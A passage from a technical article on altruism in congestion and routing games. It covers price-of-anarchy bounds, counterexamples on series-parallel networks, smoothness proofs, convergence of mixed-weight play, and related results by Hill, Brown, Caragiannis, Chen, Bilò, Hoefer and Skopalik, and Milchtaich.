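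Suppose half the drivers become altruists. Each of the two mixed routes has a marginal cost of three hours, the same as the bypass, so the altruists are indifferent and may take the bypass. The selfish drivers then take the narrow road on both legs. One unit of them puts as much traffic on each narrow road as two units did before, so their trips still take two hours. The total is 2 + 3 = 5. If the wide-wide route were open, the altruists would take it, because its marginal cost is only two hours, and the total would remain 4.

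With the wide-wide route closed, this is Braess's network with a bypass, because the midpoint then works like a one-way link from one narrow road to the other. So the example also shows that harm is possible in a network that is not series-parallel, even if every driver can use every route in it.

### A counterexample with every route open

Hill and Brown's two conditions are not sufficient. The following network satisfies both and is series-parallel, but altruists make it slower. Thirteen units of traffic travel either by a bypass or in two legs, using road P or Q for the first leg and R or S for the second. Every driver may take any of these five routes.

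| Road | Latency | Traffic if all are selfish | Traffic with one altruistic unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (first leg) | 4 + x | 0.83 | 1 |
| Q (first leg) | x | 4.83 | 5 |
| R (second leg) | x/2 | 5.67 | 5 |
| S (second leg) | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Bypass | 4 + x/2 | 7.33 | 7 |
| Total delay | | 99.67 | 100 |

In the last column the altruists take P and then S. This route has a marginal cost of 6 + 5 = 11, the same as P followed by R and the bypass, while routes through Q have a higher one. The selfish drivers use either Q and R or the bypass, which both take 7.5. This is therefore an equilibrium. The altruists take 10 instead of 7.67, which adds 2.33 to their total travel time, while the twelve selfish units each save 0.17, or 2 in total.

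The result also holds when the altruists are not indifferent. With half a unit of altruists, P followed by S is strictly their best route, and the total is 99.75, still above the all-selfish total.

The altruists leave R to reduce delay for the drivers on it. This makes the two-leg trip faster and attracts selfish drivers from the bypass, some of whom end up on Q, where an additional car causes the most delay. A lemma in Hill and Brown's proof requires that no route used by selfish drivers loses traffic when altruists turn selfish, but in the table, traffic on Q followed by R falls from 5 to 4.83 when they do.

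The harm in this example is a third of one per cent, well below Brown's limit of about 8 per cent for this mixture, but the example shows that equal access does not guarantee an improvement on every series-parallel network. It does not contradict an earlier, narrower theorem by Sekar and colleagues, which Hill and Brown cite. That theorem covers linear latencies on networks made of pieces joined end to end, where every route through a piece has at least one road that no other route uses. Parallel roads meet this condition. The five-road network does not, because the bypass runs alongside both legs and each two-leg route shares both its roads with other routes.

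### How altruistic a partial fleet should be

If a designer controls only some of the cars, full altruism may be the wrong policy for them. In *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2023), Hill and Brown asked which routing policy for autonomous vehicles is beneficial over a wide range of networks and adoption rates. In their later paper, they cite it for the finding that partial altruism can reduce the risk from both selfishness and a mixed population.

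In the three-road family, suppose the fleet has an altruism weight of α and road A takes 1 + αp hours instead of 1 + p. The fleet is then just willing to leave B, and the harm is αp times the smaller of the two shares, so halving α halves the possible harm. The first part of Brown's argument also holds with p replaced by αp. If every driver can use every route of a series-parallel network, a fleet that makes up a share f of the traffic can raise total delay by at most a factor of 1 + αpf.

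A small fleet may lose little by having a low weight. On Pigou's roads, a fleet with a share f of up to one half leaves the narrow road completely once α reaches f/(1 − f). For a fleet of 10 per cent, a weight of 1/9 is enough to lower the social cost from 1 to 0.91, as full altruism would. With linear latencies, the possible harm on the networks just described is at most about 1.1 per cent at that weight, compared with 10 per cent at full altruism. The choice is harder for a fleet that makes up half the traffic, which needs α = 1 to get the whole benefit on Pigou's roads. Lowering α to 1/2 raises the social cost there from 3/4 to 7/9, but reduces the worst three-road harm from 50 per cent to 25 per cent.

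Real populations would probably contain many different weights. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) studies drivers who accept any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest. The paper mentions altruism only as related work, but altruists are also drivers of this kind. When latencies are polynomials of degree p, the altruistic term αxℓ′(x) is at most αp times the latency, so a driver with a weight of at most α never takes a route more than 1 + αp times as long as the fastest one available. The paper's bounds therefore apply with ε = αp for any distribution of weights up to α.

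On series-parallel networks where all routes are open, this gives a factor of 1 + αp. For linear latencies and full altruists the factor is 2, so it doesn't improve on Brown's 1.5. The bound for general networks is more useful, because Brown's theorem does not cover them. For linear latencies it is 1/(1 − √(α/(1 + α))) up to α = 1/3, and 4(1 + α)/(3 − α) above that:

| Highest weight α in the population | Limit on social cost relative to all selfish |
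|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 4 |

These upper bounds hold on Braess-type networks and for any number of origins and destinations. They are probably too pessimistic, because the traffic patterns that reach them need not be equilibria of altruistic drivers. At full altruism the bound is (1 + p)^(p+1), which is 27 for quadratic latencies (p = 2).

### Harm with only two choices

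Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) studied altruists outside routing in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*. They modeled a large population where everyone chooses between the same two actions. An individual's payoff depends linearly on the share u of the population that picks the first action, and altruists move in whichever direction raises the average payoff. They proved that altruists can lower the average payoff only if there are enough of them and the average payoff is a convex function of u, so that each additional person who cooperates does more good the more people already cooperate.

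One example is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 22 and the cooperator gets 1. When a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 18u² − 17u + 20. The average is 20 if everyone is selfish, because they all defect, and 21 if everyone cooperates, but it falls to a minimum of about 16 at u = 17/36. At that minimum, a small change in u has no first-order effect on the average, so altruists have no reason to switch. If at least 17/36 of the population (about 47 per cent) is altruistic, this mix is therefore an equilibrium, with an average payoff 20 per cent below the selfish one.

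Altruists would not stay at exactly this point for long, because any disturbance makes one direction better than the other. But the harm does not depend on their staying there. If 60 per cent of people are altruists and all of them cooperate, each sees that one more defector would lower the average, so they keep cooperating and the average is 16.3. In a mixed population where all the altruists cooperate, the average returns to 20 only when 17 out of 18 people are altruists. It is also an equilibrium for all the altruists to defect, which would do no harm.

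When the average payoff is concave, altruists stop at the best point they can reach. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 6 while the cooperator gets 1. Altruists then cooperate until three quarters of the population does so, and the average payoff rises from 2 to 3.125. The average payoff is also concave on two parallel roads with linear latencies, because it is the negative of total delay, which is convex in the traffic. Altruists can therefore do harm on roads with linear latencies only if there is at least a third option, such as road A in the three-road example.

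## Finitely many players: how altruism can worsen the worst equilibrium

In the road networks of the last section, altruists did harm only when selfish drivers shared the roads with them. When players are few enough to affect one another noticeably, a population in which everybody has the same altruism weight can also do worse than a selfish one. Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2010 that in atomic games with linear latencies and a common weight α, the price of anarchy is

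(5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

This is 2.5 for selfish players, 2.8 at α = 1/2 and 3 for full altruists.

### Two drivers in each other's way

Two drivers share two short roads, p and q, each taking one hour per user. Driver 1 can go directly by q, or take p and then a detour of 1 + α hours. Driver 2 can go directly by p, or take q and then a detour of the same length. If both go directly, each has a road to itself and needs one hour, so the social cost is 2, which is optimal.

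Now suppose both take the long way, so that driver 1 is on p and driver 2 is on q. Each trip takes 2 + α hours, and the social cost is 4 + 2α. If driver 1 switched to q, that road would have two users and take two hours. Driver 1 would save α hours and driver 2 would lose one hour. Driver 1 gives driver 2's time weight α, so the loss exactly offsets the saving and driver 1 has no reason to switch. The same is true of driver 2. The long way is therefore an equilibrium, and the ratio of its cost to the optimum is 2 + α, which rises from 2 to 3 as α goes from 0 to 1.

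The game changes with α here, so I fix the detours at an hour and a half. Two selfish drivers who start on the long way need 2.5 hours each. Driver 1 switches to q and saves half an hour. Driver 2's trip now takes 3.5 hours, so driver 2 switches to p, and both trips take an hour. If both drivers have α = 0.6, neither makes the first switch, because it saves the mover 30 minutes but adds an hour to the other driver's trip, which counts as 36 minutes. Both therefore keep needing 2.5 hours. Each stays on the long way to avoid delaying the other, who is on the long way only because the first driver is blocking the direct road. Switching together would save each of them an hour and a half, but the long routes are still an equilibrium because neither driver would switch alone.

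Chen and colleagues explain that the price of anarchy rises because one player's move can affect many others, and altruists give those effects more weight, so they accept more states as stable. This tendency has exceptions. In the two-driver version of Pigou's network from the first section, both selfish drivers can be on the narrow road at equilibrium. An altruist would leave that road, since the wide road takes no longer and the move saves the other driver half an hour. Altruism moves players away from resources they share and keeps them off resources that others are using. This helps when a player is on a crowded resource, but it can do harm when someone else is using the resource the player ought to use.

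At α = 1 every player minimises the social cost, so an equilibrium is a local optimum, meaning a state that no single player can improve by changing route. A program that searches for good routes by changing one player's route at a time can therefore get stuck at a total delay three times the lowest possible.

### The proof, and what else it covers

The upper bound comes from a type of argument that Roughgarden named smoothness and that Chen and colleagues adapted to altruists. Let s be an equilibrium and s* an optimal state. Imagine that player i alone switches to the option it has in s*. Since s is an equilibrium, i's delay in s is at most its delay after the switch plus α times the extra delay that the switch causes the others. Adding this up over all players gives

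C(s) ≤ Σ (delay of i after its switch + α · extra delay for the others).

Each term of the sum on the right-hand side refers to a hypothetical state in which one player has switched. A game is smooth if, for any two states s and s*, this sum is at most λC(s*) + μC(s), where λ and μ are fixed numbers and μ is below 1. It follows that C(s) is at most λ/(1 − μ) times C(s*).

With linear latencies, one can check smoothness one resource at a time. It is enough to consider resources whose delay equals the number of users, because a road with latency 3x works like three such roads in a row, and a fixed delay works like roads that each have a single user. Suppose a resource has x users in s and y users in s*. Each of the y users would meet a delay of at most x + 1 on arrival and would slow x others by one unit each. Each of the x users would relieve x − 1 others by leaving. The resource therefore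 contributes at most the left-hand side of

y(x + 1 + αx) − αx(x − 1) ≤ (5 + 4α)/3 · y² + (1 − α)/3 · x²,

and the inequality holds for all whole numbers x and y. Reading off λ = (5 + 4α)/3 and μ = (1 − α)/3 gives the ratio (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The two sides are equal when y = 1 and x is 1 or 2, which are the numbers of users in the three-player game from the first section. Chen and colleagues turn that game into an exact worst case for every α by raising the time on each of the three h resources to 1 + α hours per user. If all players take the long option, each needs 5 + 4α hours, compared with 2 + α at the optimum. A player who switches alone saves α hours but adds one hour in total to the others' times, so the player is indifferent, as in the two-driver game. The two-driver game reaches the bound only at α = 1.

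The proof uses the equilibrium only to compare each player's cost with the cost of one fixed alternative. Like the nonatomic bounds, the bound therefore also applies to the average social cost of players who choose again each day and never settle down, as long as no fixed choice would have been noticeably better for any of them. It also holds for players who choose at random or coordinate through a common signal.

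Smoothness also gives a bound when players have unequal weights, although a less precise one. If M is the highest weight and m the lowest, Chen and colleagues' bound is (5 + 2M + 2m)/(2 − M + 2m), which is 7 for a mixture of selfish players and full altruists. In *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*, Bilò (2013) used linear programming to bound equilibria in which nobody randomises, and got 4 for the same mixture. He found no examples that match this bound, so the true figure for mixed populations may be lower. He also proved that an equilibrium exists for any mixture of weights when latencies are linear, which is not always true for other latencies.

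### The best equilibrium improves

Altruism has the opposite effect on the price of stability. In the two-driver game with detours of an hour and a half, the direct routes are an equilibrium at every weight from 0 to 1. More generally, full altruists always have an optimal equilibrium, because no player can reduce the total delay when it is already at its minimum.

For weights α between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues use the same kind of potential function as in the nonatomic case, a weighted average of the selfish potential and the social cost. When x players use a resource whose delay equals its number of users, the selfish potential is 1 + 2 + … + x = x(x + 1)/2, which is between half the resource's social cost of x² and all of it. The weighted average is therefore between (1 + α)/2 times the social cost and the social cost itself. The state that minimises the average is an equilibrium,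 and its social cost is at most 2/(1 + α) times the optimum.

Bilò found the exact price of stability, which is (√3 + 1)/(√3 + α) when converted to the α scale. The table compares it with the price of anarchy. The last column is for games in which each player picks one resource from a shared list.

| Common weight α | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium, one resource from a shared list |
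|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 1.58 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.38 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 1.22 | 1.14 |
| 0.75 | 2.91 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As α rises from 0 to 1, the best equilibrium improves by slightly more than the worst one worsens, which Bilò describes as compensation. This compensates only players who can choose their equilibrium, for example when somebody proposes a routing plan to all of them at once. Altruists are likely to follow a good plan, since it is stable. Without such a plan, their outcome depends more on where they happen to start than it does for selfish players.

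### One resource each

The last column of the table gives another result of Caragiannis and colleagues, for symmetric singleton games, such as those in which each player sends a job to one of several machines. With linear latencies, the price of anarchy in these games is 4/(3 + α), which falls as altruism rises.

It is harder for players to get stuck in a suboptimal assignment here. If one machine has more jobs than in the optimum, another must have fewer. Moving a job from the first to the second never raises the total delay, because each additional job on a machine adds at least as much delay as the one before. A player with α = 1 on the first machine would make any move that lowers the total, so an equilibrium of full altruists is optimal.

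If a share a of the players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the bound is (4 − 2a)/(3 − a). At a = 1/2 this is 1.2, compared with 1.14 if every player has a weight of one half. The proof in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* separates the machines that have at least one altruist from those that have none. Some optimal assignment puts at least as many jobs on each machine with an altruist as the equilibrium does, so altruists never overload a machine. The usual bound of 4/3 applies to the selfish players on the other machines.

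The improvement depends on all players having the same list of machines. Suppose the delay for each job on machines A, B, C and D is 9, 3, 1 and 1 hours times the number of jobs on that machine. Player 1 can use A or B, player 2 can use B or C, and player 3 can use C or D. With the players on A, B and C, the total delay is 13 hours. If player 1 moved to B, it would save three hours and player 2 would lose three. If player 2 moved to C, it would save one hour and player 3 would lose one. Player 3 gains nothing by moving to D. Full altruists therefore stay where they are. If everyone moved one machine along, the total would be only 5 hours, and selfish players would reach that arrangement, starting with player 2's move to C. In longer chains of this kind, with each machine three times as slow as the next, the ratio between the two totals comes arbitrarily close to 3. Caragiannis and colleagues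 showed that when players have different lists, the price of anarchy is again (5 + 4α)/(2 + α).

The improvement also depends on players making definite choices. Suppose m players each pick one of m machines at random, and the delay on a machine is the number of jobs on it. The expected total delay is 2m − 1, compared with m if each player had their own machine, so ten players have an expected total of 19 instead of 10. Altruism gives them no reason to choose differently, because while the others choose at random, a player's choice of machine affects neither the expected total delay nor the player's own. Chen and colleagues conclude that the price of anarchy for random choices is at least 2 at every level of altruism. Smoothness bounds always cover random choices, so they cannot show the improvement in the table.

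### Sharing costs and opening facilities

The damage is much larger in cost-sharing games, where players who use the same facility split its fixed cost. Each user pays less when more players share a facility, so a player who leaves raises the bill for those who stay. Suppose ten players can all use a facility that costs 1 or all use one that costs 20. If they all use the expensive one, each pays 2. A player who switched to the cheap one would save 1, but the total bill for the other nine would rise from 18 to 20. At α = 1/2 that increase of 2 counts as 1, which cancels the saving. No one gains by leaving, and the group pays 20 times what it needs to.

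In general, n players with weight α can reach an equilibrium that costs n/(1 − α) times the optimum, and Chen and colleagues proved that this is the worst case. The ratio is n for selfish players and grows without limit as α approaches 1. Full altruists will not leave a shared facility to open another, however expensive the shared one is, because the group pays for both until the last user has left the first. The best equilibrium improves with altruism, as it does in congestion games. It costs at most (1 − α)Hₙ + α times the optimum, where Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this bound falls from 2.93 at α = 0 to 1.96 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1.

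Altruism doesn't change the worst case in valid utility games, which model players who open facilities that benefit the public. The total benefit depends only on which facilities are open, a new facility adds less when more are already open, and each player's payoff is at least what that player adds to the total. The price of anarchy, here the best total benefit divided by the worst at equilibrium, is 2 for any combination of altruism weights.

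A small example from Chen and colleagues shows why altruists do not help. Two sites each yield a benefit of 1 when somebody serves them. Player 1 serves either site and always earns 1. Player 2 can serve the first site or do nothing, and earns 1 only by serving the first site while player 1 is at the second. When player 1 is at the first site and player 2 does nothing, the total benefit is 1. It would be 2 if player 1 served the second site and player 2 served the first. But if only one of them switches, nobody's payoff changes, so an altruist has no reason to switch.

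### Spite and self-sacrifice

The theorems above cover weights between 0 and 1, and the results outside this range are surprising. On a road where each of x users faces a delay of x, a player with weight α behaves as if the delay were x + α(x − 1), because it slows the x − 1 other users by one unit each. This equals 1 + (1 + α)(x − 1), so each other user counts 1 + α times. Kleer and Schäfer built their 2017 model on this idea, treating altruists as people who overestimate congestion and spiteful players as people who underestimate it.

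Mild spite improves the worst case. At α = −1/4, the inequality in the smoothness proof still holds for all whole numbers, and the bad outcome in the three-player game is still an equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is 16/7, or about 2.29, compared with 2.5 for selfish players. It falls because spiteful drivers do not mind delaying each other. In the two-driver game, drivers with this weight leave the detour whenever it takes more than 45 minutes.

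Strong spite can make equilibria much worse than the optimum. A player with α = −1 perceives the same delay on a road however many others use it. If n such players choose among n identical roads, they can therefore all use the same road in equilibrium, giving a total delay of n² instead of the n they would get by spreading out. *Price of anarchy in congestion games with altruistic/spiteful players* (2020) proved the upper bound for strongly spiteful players that Kleer and Schäfer had left open. This completed the account of how the price of anarchy depends on altruism and spite when latencies are linear.

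Players may also care more about a stranger's delay than about their own. Let w be the number of minutes such a player will give up to save others one minute, so that w equals α for values up to 1. When w is above 1, the price of anarchy is 2 + w, and the two-driver game with detours of 1 + w hours reaches it. The price of stability also rises again. Bilò's formula for it gives about 0.63 + 0.37w, which is lower than the price of stability under selfishness only when w is below about 2.6.

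Here every equilibrium may be bad, because players may make sacrifices that are out of proportion to the benefit. Suppose one driver has to use a road on which each trip takes as many hours as there are drivers, and a second driver can either join it or take an eleven-hour detour. If they share the road, each drives for two hours, for a total of four. A second driver with w = 10 counts the first driver's time ten times as much as their own, so they take the detour, adding nine hours to their own trip to save the first driver one. The total is then twelve hours.

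### Are the worst cases contrived?

In every worst-case game in this section, the players are exactly indifferent about leaving the bad equilibrium, as the theorem of Hill and colleagues from the first section requires. The theorem allows for tolls that depend only on conditions on each road. It therefore covers altruists, because a common weight α has the same effect as a toll of α(x − 1) · (ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)) on each road with x users. Hill and colleagues argue that games with this property need fine-tuning and are likely to be rare, and that players who choose at random between equally good options would easily escape the bad equilibrium.

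Hill and colleagues examine how much of the problem this removes by asking how bad an equilibrium can be if players have a definite preference for it. They measure that preference by the stability margin, S, which is the total of how much each player's perceived cost would rise if it alone switched to its option in the optimum, divided by the social cost of the equilibrium. They use linear programming to compute upper bounds on the price of anarchy for different values of S. With eight players and latencies up to cubic, the bound falls steadily as S grows, with or without tolls.

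For linear latencies, the smoothness proof gives a simple formula. A margin of S strengthens the first inequality of the proof, with (1 + S)C(s) in place of C(s), and the ratio becomes at most

(5 + 4α)/(2 + α + 3S).

At S = 0.2 this is 1.92 for selfish players and 2.5 for full altruists. The second figure is exact, because the two-driver game with detours of an hour and a half reaches it. Full altruists in that game take five hours in total instead of the optimal two, and each would see its perceived cost rise by half an hour if it switched. So the worst cases are fragile, but an equilibrium where altruists have 2.5 times the optimal total cost need not be. The difference between altruists and selfish players is larger at this margin than in the worst case.

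Chen and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Milchtaich that seems to contradict this. According to it, altruism can lower a group's material payoff only if the equilibria involved are unstable. In the two-driver game, this holds for each equilibrium separately. The direct routes take two hours at every weight, and the long way takes five hours at every weight at which it is stable. Altruism does harm by changing which equilibria exist. With detours of an hour and a half, the long way becomes an equilibrium once α reaches one half, and players already on it then have no reason to leave. Players who start on the direct routes are unaffected.

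### Why large crowds escape

An earlier section showed that a common altruism weight never increases total delay when drivers are infinitesimally small. We can gradually turn the two-driver game into such a game by replacing each driver with m drivers, who each carry 1/m of that driver's traffic, and increasing m. We suppose that everyone takes the long way.

A driver who switches from p to q adds 1/m hours to the trip of each of the m drivers on q, which is an hour in total. The switch also saves the m − 1 other drivers on p a total of (m − 1)/m hours, so the net harm to others is only 1/m hours. In the original game, p has a single driver, so switching saves nobody else time and the net harm to others is the full hour.

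The long way is then an equilibrium only if the detour takes at most (1 + α)/m hours, so the ratio to the optimum is at most 1 + (1 + α)/m. With ten drivers in each group, full altruists can end up at 1.2 times the optimum, compared with 3 times when each group has one driver. In the limit of very small drivers, everyone takes the direct route whatever their altruism weight.

The general reason is that small drivers can shift traffic between routes in tiny amounts, and if xℓ(x) is convex on every road, a traffic pattern that no tiny shift improves is optimal. When each player must move a whole trip at once, every sequence of moves from one good state to another may pass through worse states, and an altruist will not make the first move into one.

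Having many players does not by itself prevent the problem. A city with a thousand separate copies of the two-driver game has two thousand drivers, and full altruists there can still end up with three times the lowest total delay. The problem depends on how many players share each resource. The inequality in the smoothness proof is exact for resources with one or two users at the equilibrium, so the warning applies most strongly where a few players share each resource, such as large computing jobs spread over many machines.

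## Whether altruistic play settles down

The price of anarchy describes equilibria, so it is of little use when players never reach one. Selfish players in an atomic congestion game can always reach an equilibrium, and so can altruists who all have the same weight. If the weights differ, the game may have no state in which every player is content, and the players may keep switching forever.

### Why selfish players stop switching

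Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every atomic congestion game has a pure equilibrium, in which each player makes a definite choice instead of picking at random. His proof uses a potential function like the one for nonatomic games, with individual players in place of a continuum. The potential, Φ, is the sum over all resources of the delays that each resource's users would meet if they arrived one at a time. A player who switches can be treated as the last to arrive on both the resources it leaves and those it joins, so Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's delay.

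Every switch that helps the mover lowers Φ, so the players can never return to an earlier state. The game has finitely many states, so the switching must stop, and it stops only when nobody can gain by moving alone.

The proof still works when all players have the same altruism weight α, because every improving switch lowers the weighted average of Φ and the social cost C used in the earlier sections. If the weights differ, a switch that lowers one player's average of Φ and C can raise another's.

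### An altruist who never settles

Hoefer and Skopalik show in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that play may never end, even with only four players and two identical resources. Three of the players are selfish and the fourth is a full altruist. The delay on each resource is 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four.

Suppose two players use each resource. Everyone's delay is 8 and the total is 32. The altruist switches because that lowers the total to 3 × 9 + 4 = 31. A selfish player on the fuller resource now has a delay of 9 and would have 8 on the other, so it switches too. Each resource has two users again, so the altruist moves once more. The remaining states are also unstable, because a selfish player gains by leaving when all four players share a resource or when the three selfish ones do.

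The altruist joins the more crowded resource because delay rises more from the first user to the second than from the second to the third. A second user has a delay of 8 and adds 4 to the first user's delay, which raises the total by 12. A third user has a delay of 9 and adds 1 to the delay of each of the other two, which raises the total by only 11. The altruist would therefore rather be third than second, while a selfish player always prefers the emptier resource. Moving adds 1 to the altruist's own delay and takes 1 off the total, so any altruism weight above one half keeps the cycle going.

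Endless switching does not necessarily make the total worse. In this game the total alternates between 31 and 32, while four selfish players would settle at 32. If players may choose at random, the game has an equilibrium in which each player tosses a coin, but the expected total is 33.

### Linear delays

Hoefer and Skopalik found that with linear delays, ax + b, play settles for any mixture of weights. The reason is that two players who share such a resource slow each other by the same amount, a. The delay a player suffers from others is therefore equal to the delay it causes them. Call this amount H, and let h be the time the player would need if it had its resources to itself. Its own delay is h + H, and its perceived cost is h + (1 + α)H. Dividing by 1 + α does not change what the player prefers, and gives

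h/(1 + α) + H.

H now has the same weight for everyone. One potential function is the sum of h/(1 + α) over all players, each with its own α, plus the harm between each pair of players, counted once. When a player switches, this sum changes by exactly as much as that player's h/(1 + α) + H, because the switch does not affect the other players' h or the harm between other pairs. Hoefer and Skopalik's formula is twice this sum.

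The argument depends on where the differences between players come from. If players instead experienced different linear delays on the same resource, the game might have no potential. The proof also gives no useful limit on how long the switching lasts. The number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the game, as it can for selfish players.

### Convex delays

With steeper delays, the harm drivers do to each other is no longer equal. On a road with delay x², a third driver has a delay of 9 instead of the 1 it would have alone, so the other two add 8 to its delay. But it raises each of their delays from 4 to 9, adding 10 in total.

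With convex delays, an equilibrium still exists if each player uses a single resource. Convexity makes an altruist's perceived delay on a resource rise with the number of users, so players of every weight prefer resources with fewer users, and earlier theorems about such games give an efficient way to compute an equilibrium. The same holds for matroid games, in which a player whose set of resources is not its best can always improve it by swapping one resource, as when everyone picks any three machines from a list. These theorems do not rule out an endless sequence of improving moves.

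Routes through a network are different, because a driver often has to change several roads at once. Hoefer and Skopalik's proof contains the following small game, with travel times given here in minutes. When x drivers use a road, road P takes 2.4x² minutes and road Q takes x². Two selfish drivers always use Q. A third selfish driver takes either P and then Q, or a bypass that takes 18.5 minutes. An altruist takes either Q, or P and then a stretch that takes 17 minutes.

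| Third selfish driver | Altruist | Selfish driver's trip | Total delay | Who moves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | Q | 18.4 | 66.4 | Altruist |
| P and Q | P | 18.6 | 63.2 | Selfish driver |
| Bypass | P | 18.5 | 45.9 | Altruist |
| Bypass | Q | 18.5 | 45.5 | Selfish driver, back to the first row |

By returning to P and Q, the selfish driver saves itself a tenth of a minute and adds 20.9 minutes to the total. Even so, the altruist does no harm here. If it were selfish, it would stay on Q, and play would settle in the first row, which has the highest total of the four.

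Deciding whether a given network has an equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case. Hoefer and Skopalik prove this for networks with one altruist, the same start and destination for all drivers, and quadratic delays on only two roads.

Their proof for players who each use one resource, with concave delays and different lists of options, shows where the difficulty comes from. It gives the altruist in the four-player game a third resource, with delay 7x + 3. If the altruist is alone there, it adds 10 to the total delay, less than the 11 or 12 it would add by joining the three selfish players, so it stays there and play settles. If another player is using the third resource, the altruist would add 24 by joining, so it returns to the other two resources and the cycle starts again. The proof then adds players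 who can all keep off the third resource only if a certain logical formula has a solution, and deciding whether such formulas have one is a standard NP-hard problem.

The table collects the results for populations with mixed weights.

| Delays | One resource each | Routes through a network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Play always settles | Play always settles |
| Convex | An equilibrium exists and is easy to compute | There may be none, and deciding is NP-hard |
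| Any that rise with use | There may be none; deciding is easy if all players have the same options, and NP-hard if not | There may be none, and deciding is NP-hard |

### Players of different sizes

The linear result assumes that every player adds the same amount of traffic. Suppose instead that there are two machines, each with a delay equal to its total load. An altruist has a job of size 5, and four selfish players have jobs of size 10, 1, 1 and 1. The big selfish job avoids the altruist's machine and the small jobs avoid the big job, so the small jobs end up with the altruist. The altruist can then lower the sum of the five delays from 42 to 39 by moving in with the big job, since that slows only one other player. The big job leaves, the small jobs leave after it, and the cycle begins again.

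The cycle stops if the altruist counts delay per unit of load instead of per player. Moving in with the big job would then raise the social cost from 164 to 234, so the altruist stays put. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that, with linear delays, counting per unit of load gives a potential for any mixture of weights. If altruists count per player, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard even with three identical machines and one altruist. A designer who builds altruism into software would have to decide whether a large job's delay counts for more than a small one's, and that choice affects whether the system settles.

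### How many altruists an optimum needs

Hoefer and Skopalik consider an authority that can persuade some selfish players to become full altruists, and they define two thresholds for how many it must persuade. The optimal stability threshold is the smallest number at which at least one equilibrium is optimal, and the optimal anarchy threshold is the smallest number at which every equilibrium is optimal.

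In the four-player game with delays 4, 8, 9 and 11, the optimum puts three players on one resource and one on the other. With one or two altruists there is no equilibrium, because an altruist leaves any even split and any group of three includes a selfish player, who leaves it. With three altruists, the only stable arrangement has the altruists sharing one resource with a delay of 9 each and the selfish player alone on the other with a delay of 4. Adding altruists to this game therefore first eliminates the equilibrium and then creates a new one at the optimum.

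When each player uses one resource, a computer can find the smallest set of altruists that makes a given optimum stable. The optimum fixes how many places each resource has, and the program finds the assignment of players to places in which the fewest players would leave if selfish. Those players must become altruists, and they then stay where they are put because no single move improves on an optimum. The method also works if players have their own prices for accepting a place, and a suitable payment rule then makes it best for them to report those prices honestly.

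In networks, finding the fewest altruists that make an optimum stable is NP-hard, even with linear delays on a series-parallel network and only three players. In Hoefer and Skopalik's example, one driver takes a bypass and two drivers travel through a chain of road pairs, each with a faster and a slower road. The optimum is stable among selfish drivers only if those two can split the slower roads so that their trips take equal time. Deciding whether they can amounts to deciding whether a list of numbers splits into two groups with equal sums, a classic NP-hard problem. But for nonatomic games with a single start and destination, Alexis Kaporis and Paul Spirakis had earlier given a method for computing the smallest altruistic share that makes an optimum stable.

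Sometimes no number of altruists is enough to make every equilibrium optimal. Suppose three players choose between a resource with delays of 16, 32 and 36 for one, two and three users, and another that always takes 45. If all three use the first, the total delay is 108. If one leaves, it rises to 2 × 32 + 45 = 109, and if a second leaves too, it falls to 16 + 90 = 106. Even if all three are altruists, none of them leaves first, because that would raise the total. This cannot happen when delays are convex and every player chooses one resource from the same list.

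### Jobs that wait for each other

How a machine schedules its jobs also affects whether altruistic play settles down. Suppose a machine has jobs that take 1, 2 and 3 hours. Under a shortest-first rule, they finish after 1, 3 and 6 hours. Under time-sharing, where the machine divides its capacity equally among unfinished jobs, they finish after 3, 5 and 6 hours. The finishing times add up to 10 hours under shortest-first and 14 under time-sharing.

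Selfish players settle under both rules. When players have different altruism weights, play still always settles under time-sharing, and a computer can find an equilibrium efficiently. The argument for linear delays applies because two jobs on the same machine delay each other by the length of the shorter one. Under shortest-first, a long job waits for a short one but does not delay it. Hoefer and Skopalik report that no potential function exists in general under this rule, even for four players and two identical machines, although shortest-first is the better rule for any fixed assignment of jobs. In *Stability and Convergence in Selfish Scheduling with Altruistic Agents*, Hoefer and Skopalik (2009) found similar problems under a variety of standard rules for machines. With altruists, the game may have no pure equilibrium, or improving moves may cycle.

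### When more altruism lowers payoffs

Players who all share one weight do settle, but they may be worse off than selfish players would be. Milchtaich (2012), in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite*, studied how players' material payoffs, which leave out any concern for others, change as everyone's weight rises together. A gradual increase in altruism raises these payoffs or leaves them unchanged if the equilibrium is stable, but lowers them if it is what he calls definitely unstable.

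His notion of stability is static, meaning it depends only on incentives and not on any model of how players adjust. An equilibrium is stable if, when players switch one at a time from it to any nearby alternative, the movers lose on average over all orders of moving. It is definitely unstable if they gain. In a game where players' improving moves lower a potential, a stable state is a strict local minimum of that potential.

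In his main example, two firms make the same good at no cost and sell it at a price of [(Q + 0.4) ln(Q + 1.4)]^(−3/2), where Q is their total output. The game has two equilibria, and in both the firms produce more than would maximise their joint profit. If the firms are selfish, each earns about 0.16 in the stable equilibrium and 0.05 in the unstable one. If each gives the other's profit a weight of 0.05, each earns about 0.27 in the stable equilibrium and 0.015 in the unstable one.

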